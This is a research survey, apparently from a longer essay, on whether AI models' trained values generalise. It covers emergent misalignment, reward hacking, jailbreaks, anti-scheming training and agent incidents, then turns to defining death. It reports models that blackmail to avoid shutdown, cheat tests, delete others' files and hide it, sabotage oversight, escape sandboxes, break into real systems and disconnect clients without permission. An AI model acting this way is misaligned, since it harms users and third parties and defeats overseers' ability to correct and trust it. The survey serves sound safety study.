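In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same spread from many kinds of bad advice. They trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics or science. When a version trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

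Reinforcement learning also made the model broadly misaligned, which is more surprising. Written examples of bad advice contain a lot of information, and another model wrote these after being instructed to be wrong, so a model trained on them might simply have copied that model's attitude. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a number for each of its own answers. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify" for the model, perhaps because it already has a representation of it.

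To look for that representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They built it from GPT-4o's pretraining text and compared the model's activations before and after it learned to give bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased the most and strengthened each one to test its effect. Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment.

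The most effective feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When the researchers strengthened this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Misaligned models behaved better when the researchers pushed their activations the other way. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Some reasoning models mentioned a new character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their chains of thought.

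Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on absurd advice, while the absurd advice led to more satirical answers. As in the worked example, this may be because an ignorant person is unlikely to give a wrong answer full of accurate technical detail, whereas advice never to see a doctor could well be a joke.

If a character is found only after harmful fine-tuning, the fine-tuning might have created it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed and comparing them with random ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on reading a question, before the harmful fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Even the base model's activations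 could predict this.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied where a misaligned model's harmful character comes from. They strengthened single features in aligned open models, which raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The harmful character therefore seems to come from concepts that people wrote about, not from anything specific to computer code.

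### Birds and composers

Late in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported "weird generalisation" experiments, in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour more broadly and harm had little to do with the change. They trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. Another model, trained to talk like the friendly Terminator from the second film, behaved like the murderous one from the first when told the year was 1984.

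In a third experiment, reported in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer (Wagner). The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When prompts didn't ask for that format, the trained model behaved normally and identified itself as ChatGPT. When they did, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions.

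The model combined many small facts, such as a harmless liking for Wagner, identified the person they fitted, and took on other traits it had learned about him. The argument about values relies on this kind of extrapolation, in which a model uses what it has learned from text to go well beyond its training examples.

### Cheating on the tests

The insecure code and Hitler biography datasets are artificial, but ordinary training can reward bad behaviour by accident. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, automatic tests check the model's code. A model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

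Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers, reports that when its researchers trained Claude to cheat in this way, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to ask for the cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

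Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. They then tested it in situations including one where a trading assistant could gain more influence by framing a human colleague. Models became more misaligned as they learned to cheat, but those that had permission to cheat scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to.

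The results from other groups are mixed. Golechha and colleagues also reproduced the spread in 2026 but found no measurable benefit from permission. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It showed no misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Learning to cheat seems to lead to related kinds of dishonesty more reliably than to fantasizing about ruling the world.

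Jose and Stastny then tried teaching the model in advance that cheating was harmless. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The lesson appeared to work, since the model described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the other models' runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

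The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. This matters for any plan to give a model good values by explaining them, because a model can state and defend a principle without that principle determining what it learns from later rewards. The same method did work when the documents created a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views, so the difficulty seems to be overriding associations the model already has.

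A related problem has occurred outside experiments. OpenAI at first treated the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly as a security matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. We can't tell from the incident whether the models were acting as a character who will do anything to finish a job, or whether long training had made them better at pursuing rewards.

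### The concept that the examples imply

These experiments support part of the optimistic argument. Training a model to write insecure code changed its behaviour on many other subjects, through something it had learned from human writing, so the training taught more than a narrow habit. Examples of honesty in recipe cards might likewise make a model more honest about medicine.

Some evidence suggests that training on good examples can improve a model's behaviour beyond the subject of those examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, its misaligned answers had almost disappeared. The same number of examples of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. But the model had been a well-behaved assistant before it learned to write insecure code, so the good examples may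 have restored its earlier character, which is easier than creating a new one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A few good examples also seemed to repair its models at once, but much of this effect was due to the length of the replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

The experiments count against the idea that developers choose the concept a model learns. A company that wanted a model to write flawed code for testing security software might collect the same examples that Betley and colleagues used, without wanting the model to act like a villain. The model would learn from what the examples imply, with no information about the company's purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce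 than misalignment confined to one task.

This could make the raters' mistakes discussed earlier more serious. An assistant that learns from them to be a bluffer may mislead people anywhere, whereas one that learns to say what raters believe will mislead people only where the raters are wrong.

A few bad examples among many good ones usually have little visible effect. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary conversation, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. But the "toxic persona" feature in Wang and colleagues' models was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though their test found no misaligned answers at that level.

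### Good behaviour with exceptions

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good examples into harmful training data can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, which had nothing to do with the sea. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

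The original control experiment had a similar exception. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had asked for behaved well on standard questions, as Betley and colleagues had reported. But when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training examples, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned on average, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

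Permitting a behavior in the instructions can leave exceptions too. The researchers repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when playing a role. The trained models rarely claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but almost always did with that one. In many cases they also did so when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. That instruction should have prevented the claim if the models had been following the meaning of the original, so they seem to have relied partly on its wording.

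These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the optimistic argument, in which post-training attaches behaviour to a concept once and for all. A model may learn to be honest except in certain contexts, and a developer who doesn't test those contexts will see only the honest behaviour. More training on good examples did reduce the exceptions. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, a GPT-4o model previously trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions that resembled programming tasks, still about ten times its rate on ordinary questions.

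### Is there one character?

On the simplest reading of persona selection, a model trained on harmful examples takes on a harmful character and would describe itself as harmful. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this with six versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 32B. They showed each version a description of an aligned AI system and a description of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

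The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet the security and legal advice versions were among the most harmful of the six. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, their worst answer was harmful more than 90% of the time.

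The insecure-code version also usually did not identify its harmful answers as its own. Shown one of its answers beside an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour was almost unrelated to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned. Training can evidently change how a model behaves while barely changing how it describes itself. A developer who judged such a model by asking about its values would conclude that it was safe.

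Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play any character. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 people. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. After training on insecure code it did so 73% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Its answers for the same person also became less consistent, though most of that loss also occurred with secure code. The trained models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't become less capable in general. On this reading, some of the apparently villainous behavior comes from the model playing every character less consistently and more extremely. Costa and Vicente think this may happen alongside a shift toward a villainous character.

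### What might be behind the character

A more worrying possibility is that the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Marks and colleagues discuss a popular picture of this, in which the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. If the shoggoth picture is right, the Assistant's kindness and honesty are weak evidence of how the model will behave, because the network could overrule the Assistant.

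In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism called a router chooses which character to play. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so examining the characters for dishonesty would not reveal the problem.

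One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can influence text outside its own replies. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message ended just before the result, so the model had to continue writing as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

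The finding fits both a shoggoth that has acquired the Assistant's preferences and a simulator in which the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes. An operating system that simply predicted text would not be expected to favour either result. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing evidence settles the question. They doubt the shoggoth mainly because reusing characters from pretraining is an easy way for a network to meet the demands of post-training, so training is unlikely to build a new agent from nothing. This argument could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, since networks that learn chess entirely from rewards develop goal-directed behaviour without any human character to draw on. They did not notice the theory becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could in the future.

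### The argument from jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its post-training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay from February 2026, uses jailbreaks to test the optimistic argument. The rule against helping people do serious harm is simple and common in human writing. Developers have spent years training models to follow it, and have strong commercial and legal reasons to succeed. If language models learned human values easily, they should have learned this one first. Yet people still bypass new models' refusals within days of release.

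According to the essay, this is a failure of inner alignment. No rater ever approved instructions for making a nerve agent, so the training signal was right. The models also appear to know that the requests they comply with are harmful. The author concludes that the models understood the rule but learned narrower substitutes, which make them refuse only in situations like those in training.

A commenter replied that the argument treats a language model as a single agent. Many jailbreaks work by bringing out a different character, and on this view the Assistant is still aligned but is no longer the one answering. The essay's author accepted that alignment may be a property of characters, but answered that the safety of the whole system is what matters to everyone else. Alignment by default would work only if a good character were easy to train and easy to make dominant under realistic pressure.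 The commenter agreed that the second condition is not yet met, and pointed to work by Lu and colleagues on keeping models close to their default character.

Other jailbreaks tell the Assistant a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. The commenter argued that a model that believes the story has been conned, and that the story works only because the model has some moral sense to appeal to. This is a reasonable defence of the model's values, though not of its judgment, and it doesn't cover every case. Another participant objected that some successful inputs look like gibberish and can't persuade the model of anything. The participant added that we would call a person unethical if they were talked into a murder they fully knew was wrong.

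Marks and colleagues compare giving a model gibberish inputs to getting an author drunk to change how a character in a story behaves. They think such inputs exploit faults in the network that disturb its portrayal of the Assistant, and reveal little about the Assistant's values. But if a fault in the portrayal can lead a model to help with a serious crime, its good values are not enough to prevent the harm.

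Another reply was that jailbreaks show alignment to be imperfect, not absent. Someone who wants to break a model's rules can try thousands of inputs and needs only one to work. That person would break a model that refused correctly 999 times in 1,000, even though the model would behave well with almost everyone else. Jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat the man with the recipe cards, who isn't looking for a weakness. They matter much more for the stronger claim of alignment by default, because a superhuman system that searched widely for ways to reach its goals could come across the exceptions in its own values without anyone trying to find them.

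## How well has trained behaviour held up in situations slightly unlike the training?

The fifth premise of the argument about values is that good behaviour extends sensibly to cases slightly unlike the training cases. A fairer test of this than jailbreaks is to train a model for some intended value, leave certain kinds of case out of the training, and then check how the model behaves in those cases.

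Researchers usually describe how a case differs from the training by saying which features of the situation they changed. Suppose an assistant has learned to be honest from examples like the recipe cards. A medical leaflet with a missing dose changes the topic and raises the stakes. A spreadsheet instead of a typed request changes the format. If the assistant prints the cards itself before anyone has read them, it has moved from chat to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to take a series of actions. Very long tasks and work alongside other AI agents are further changes, and both have caused problems.

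Most tests change several of these at once, so a failure is hard to trace to any one of them. One convenient way to compare results is the share of bad behaviour that training removed on the held-out cases,

1 − a/b,

where b is the rate before training and a is the rate after it. A fall from 20% to 5% gives 0.75, or 75%.

### Written rules against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, ran one of the broadest tests of this kind. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to think through a short set of written rules before acting. The rules forbade covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

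o3 and o4-mini were then tested on 26 evaluations unlike the training, with more than 180 environments in total. Training cut the rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both. That is a large effect on unfamiliar cases, though an agent that did a thousand such tasks would still act covertly about three or four times.

The main confound is that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert action, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

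### Reasons and bare examples

In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* describes an experiment in which training on good responses alone reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included the ethical deliberation behind them, the rate fell to 3%.

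This fits Askell and Carlsmith's preference for explained principles, but reasons may not be the only thing that helped, because responses that include deliberation are longer and contain more information. A model that has learned to deliberate may also be more likely to consider whether it is being tested.

Anthropic also tested a larger change of situation by training a model on "difficult advice" conversations, in which the assistant advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. In the blackmail test, the model itself has a reason to misbehave and the means to do it. According to Anthropic, 3 million tokens of advice improved behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The advice could not have helped much if the model had learned only what to do in blackmail scenarios. The behaviour carried over from giving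 advice to acting, which is some of the best evidence for the fifth premise.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI also reduced the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although neither resembled the test. But good behaviour learned in chat still seems to depend partly on the chat format. When Anthropic added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat exercises, the models improved slightly faster on the agentic test.

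*Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. By then the test was well known, so later models may have read about it in pretraining, and developers had been working on this failure. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog deliberately searched for failures in new simulated workplaces and found several, including agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for someone else. Such a search can't show how common these failures are, but it shows that a perfect score on one set of dilemmas doesn't carry over to all similar ones.

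### Explaining the values first

An assistant that leaves the amount of flour blank on the grandmother's card might have learned to be honest, never to add numbers, or never to change what she wrote. Anthropic describes a method called model spec midtraining, which is intended to determine which rule a model learns from such examples. After pretraining and before training on the usual examples, researchers train the model on varied invented documents that discuss the values it is meant to have and the reasons for them. The examples then teach it to act on those values.

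The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models first taught the reasons for their intended values kept to them significantly better than models trained on examples alone, even in situations not covered in training. By contrast, Jose and Stastny failed to teach a model that cheating was harmless, but their documents worked against an association the model already had, whereas the documents and examples in the midtraining study supported each other. Explanations may help a model choose between interpretations of its examples that it already finds plausible, but they may do much less to make an implausible one convincing.

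### Newly written dilemmas

Outside researchers have tested whether Claude models follow Anthropic's constitution. They divided the constitution into 205 testable statements. For each one, another AI model invented a difficult scenario and pressed the Claude model for up to 30 turns. The researchers ran a similar test with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its own models. The figures below are the shares of scenarios with a confirmed violation.

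| Model | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Claude did better than GPT-5.2 on Anthropic's document and worse on OpenAI's. The models had learned some of their developers' particular choices and applied them to new cases. If training had only made the models generally well behaved, the same model should have done better on both documents.

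It is less clear which training was responsible for the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 had a violation rate of 15.0% on the constitution. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 7.3%, without the special training on the constitution that later models received, so ordinary improvements in post-training may explain much of the progress. The low figures also depend on the search method. A different automated search found violations that the first had missed, and the most common kind in the Claude models was made-up data, citations and mathematics.

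Most of the remaining violations involved conflicting principles. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 was monitoring a computer network at about three in the morning and noticed unusual activity. It waited about three minutes for the staff to reply, then disconnected 2,400 clients. The activity was a routine nightly backup. The constitution includes both preventing an attack and avoiding drastic action without permission. The model also treated a suspicion as a confirmed fact.

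In other scenarios, a company had told the model to play a human employee, and the model denied being an AI to users who sincerely asked. The constitution says never to do this, but it also says to follow such companies' instructions in most cases. Better generalisation alone can't fix a failure like this, because the constitution first has to specify which principle takes priority.

### Cheating on ordinary work

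These tests measured how models respond to dilemmas, while Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company keeps its test items private so that they don't get into training data. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that an agent can cheat by tampering with the scoring or by doing something off-limits. For example, one agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

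| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and any of them could presumably explain why deleting a colleague's file is wrong, so having the concept clearly isn't enough. The developer doesn't fully explain the differences either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The small differences near the top may be chance, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

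A likely cause is what each model was rewarded for. If faulty automatic checks rewarded cheating on many of its training tasks, a model that cheats elsewhere is applying what it learned. That would be a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the reward was wrong, rather than a failure to extend a learned concept to new situations. Developers seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to confirm this. Ability may matter too, since a weaker model has more reason to look for a shortcut. But Britain's AI Security Institute says, in The Decoder's report on separate cybersecurity tests, that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, "including alignment training, and not just raw capability".

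Those tests included models from the two companies that lead Gray Swan's table. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. The two sets of figures show that a low score on one kind of task is a poor guide to a model's behaviour on others. They can't show how much the companies have improved, because the models that cheated are older and breaking into a computer is a different task from tidying files.

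When UK AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute adds that they often described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. If so, they understood cheating in general but failed to recognise their own actions as cheating.

Gray Swan's tasks are mostly low-stakes, and people care about them partly because cheating on them may be a sign of more serious misbehaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this connection in a headline quotation. Some experimental evidence supports it. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, then gave it a simulated opportunity to attack another company's systems. It did so in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did.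 This resembles a milder form of emergent misalignment, with cheating spreading to more serious rule-breaking. But the cheating in that version was far more concentrated than in a normal model, so we can't infer from this result how much to worry about a score of, say, 8%.

### From working alone to working in a team

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

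Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which suggests that they weren't cheating only because they thought it was allowed. The habit also carried over to new work. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

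Moving from working alone to working with others is a small change by most standards, since the task, the rules and the model stay the same. If post-training had firmly tied these models' behaviour to a concept of honest work, one bad example shouldn't have made so much difference. The result fits the persona theory better, because a teammate's cheating is evidence about what kind of worker fits the context.

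### An exercise that turned out to be real

The most detailed study of a failure covers four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Its models were doing hacking exercises, and the instructions said they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. The exercises also differed from most training because at least two became impossible to complete as intended, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

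In July, Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. On this account, the models' values were sound. Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too generous in a fuller assessment in September. It had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and further tests gave reason to doubt what they wrote.

The assessment found biased reasoning and recklessness, both most serious in Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. The researchers showed each piece of evidence the model had received to a fresh copy of it, without the rest of the context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

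Mythos 5 seems to have had the concept of harm. Early in the incident, it wrote that its planned step would be wrong if the target were real. It then concluded that the target was probably simulated.

A lack of information does not fully explain the model's behaviour. The researchers replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, after adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

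The model stopped when harm was certain, so it had some motive to avoid harm, but the motive was too weak to make it stop, or even check, when harm was only likely. Its drive to finish the task also seems to have affected its reading of the facts, as happens with people who want a conclusion badly enough. When asked about possible harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when promised that its operators wouldn't read the answer. For the argument about values, this means that a good concept of harm can still have no effect if the model is allowed to decide for itself that nobody is there to be hurt.

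Claude Opus 4.7 failed in another way. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time, but when researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the target from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A firmer instruction from the operator stopped its actions against the target entirely. Opus 4.7 had the concept of permission and most of the facts, and it responded to the concept once someone raised it, but it lacked the habit of raising the question itself. Similarly, the models in the planetary test had learned Newton's law but didn't recognise that it applied.

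A third model, used only for research, eventually recognised a real company and stopped. But when the researchers replayed up to ten further actions from that point, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. However, when the model was told that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that it had learned to persist partly from training, where giving up rarely earns a reward.

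### What training had taught them

Many of the environments developers use to train agents are simulations. A model that thinks "this isn't real" in one of them is right, and it may still be rewarded if it then enters a colleague's card details because nobody can lose any money. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts in this way in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly in tasks where a fault made the intended solution unavailable. The rate didn't rise during training, and the company could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning.

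Anthropic found that one kind of training task helps reduce biased reasoning. These tasks are impossible by design, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic left early versions of them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made models lazy, and now calls that a mistake. In a later experiment, it started from a copy of the model saved midway through training and added a wider range of these tasks. It measured biased reasoning in 12 scenarios that were not part of training, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 for the midway copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The finished model's training also differed in other ways, such as a penalty for unnecessary questions, which could account for some of the gap between the last two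 scores.

Training models for long tasks is harder. In runs of more than a thousand steps, the researchers reminded Mythos 5, shortly before a harmful step, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did. A model that follows a principle when someone has just stated it may stop following it after a few steps.

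Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In tasks outside cybersecurity that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment, Mythos 5 attempted to escape 59% of the time, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

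### When a model suspects a test

Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The usual worry is that it behaves better, as Schoen and colleagues found for covert action. That would make trained values look sturdier than they are. In the worst case, training has taught the model to behave well when it thinks someone is checking, instead of teaching it to be honest.

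In Anthropic's simulations, by contrast, recognising the test made models behave worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, and they concluded that nothing they did would matter. The 31% and 33% figures may therefore partly overstate what these models would do to real systems. But that is little comfort, because the incidents show that a model can also mistake real surroundings for fake ones. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume that their actions have real effects unless someone explicitly says otherwise. That rule would not clearly have covered these incidents, because the instructions did say otherwise.

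Models are also bad at guessing what a test is for. Forkast describes an assessment in which Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. The model's guesses about what the testers wanted were completely wrong in about 70% of the samples examined. Such errors don't consistently raise or lower a model's score, so the score can't be fixed with a simple correction.

Researchers can reduce the problem by changing only the model's belief that it is being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes, as Schoen and colleagues did. None of the comparisons of reasons with bare examples described here includes this check, so the size of their effects is less certain than the direction. The table groups the main results by the kind of change between training and test.

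| Change from training | Study | Outcome | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests of covert action | Schoen and colleagues | 13% to 0.4% for o3 | Models often suspected a test |
| Blackmail dilemmas, bare examples | Kutasov and colleagues | 22% to 15% | Fictional scenarios |
| Blackmail dilemmas, examples with reasons | Kutasov and colleagues | 22% to 3% | Longer examples |
| From giving advice to acting | Kutasov and colleagues | 3 million tokens did as well as 84 million of test-like data | A well-known test |
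| New situations, values explained first | The Decoder | Better than examples alone | Invented training documents |
| Newly written dilemmas | Outside test of Claude's constitution | 15.0% for Sonnet 4, 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 | Other training also improved |
| New temptations, after training on impossible tasks | Anthropic | Bias score of 2.8, against 4.1 | Other differences in training |
| Private set of ordinary tasks | Gray Swan | 0.8% to 62.8% cheated | Ability and training both vary |
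| From working alone to teams | Vaid | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Acceptance may imply permission |
| From exercises to real systems | Anthropic | Harmful actions in four incidents | Instructions said there was no internet access |

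## Where does extrapolation from human concepts stop being reliable?

For most of history, nobody had to decide whether people die when the heart stops or when the brain does. A severe enough brain injury stopped a person's breathing and then their heart, and a person whose heart stopped soon lost all brain function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, this changed in the 1950s with mechanical ventilators. Patients could now have a beating heart despite brain injuries that would once have killed them, and doctors had to decide whether those patients were alive.

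In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead, and disputes broke out almost immediately. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* quotes the committee's stated purpose, "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". Patients met the criterion if they were unresponsive, had no reflexes and did not move or breathe on their own.

Past use of the word "dead" fitted both "the heart has stopped for good" and "the brain has stopped for good", so it could not settle the matter. *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, a study of the committee's files, concludes that technology, including the new machines, did not dictate the definition either. Medical researchers argued and bargained over many of its features throughout the 1960s.

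The definition of death is still disputed. Under the model law that American states adopted after 1981, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all brain function, but *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* notes that people in New Jersey can reject the brain criterion on religious grounds. A patient on a ventilator can therefore be legally dead in one state and alive in another. New techniques have complicated the circulatory criterion too, because surgeons can now restore circulation to parts of a donor's body after a doctor has declared death on the grounds that circulation had stopped permanently. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* presents a European conference's answer, which is to define death by the brain alone. In the United States, *Addressing the Problem of Brain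 Death Misdiagnosis* describes rival proposals from 2023. One would let doctors declare death even if the brain still regulates some hormones, and another would abandon brain death as a concept.

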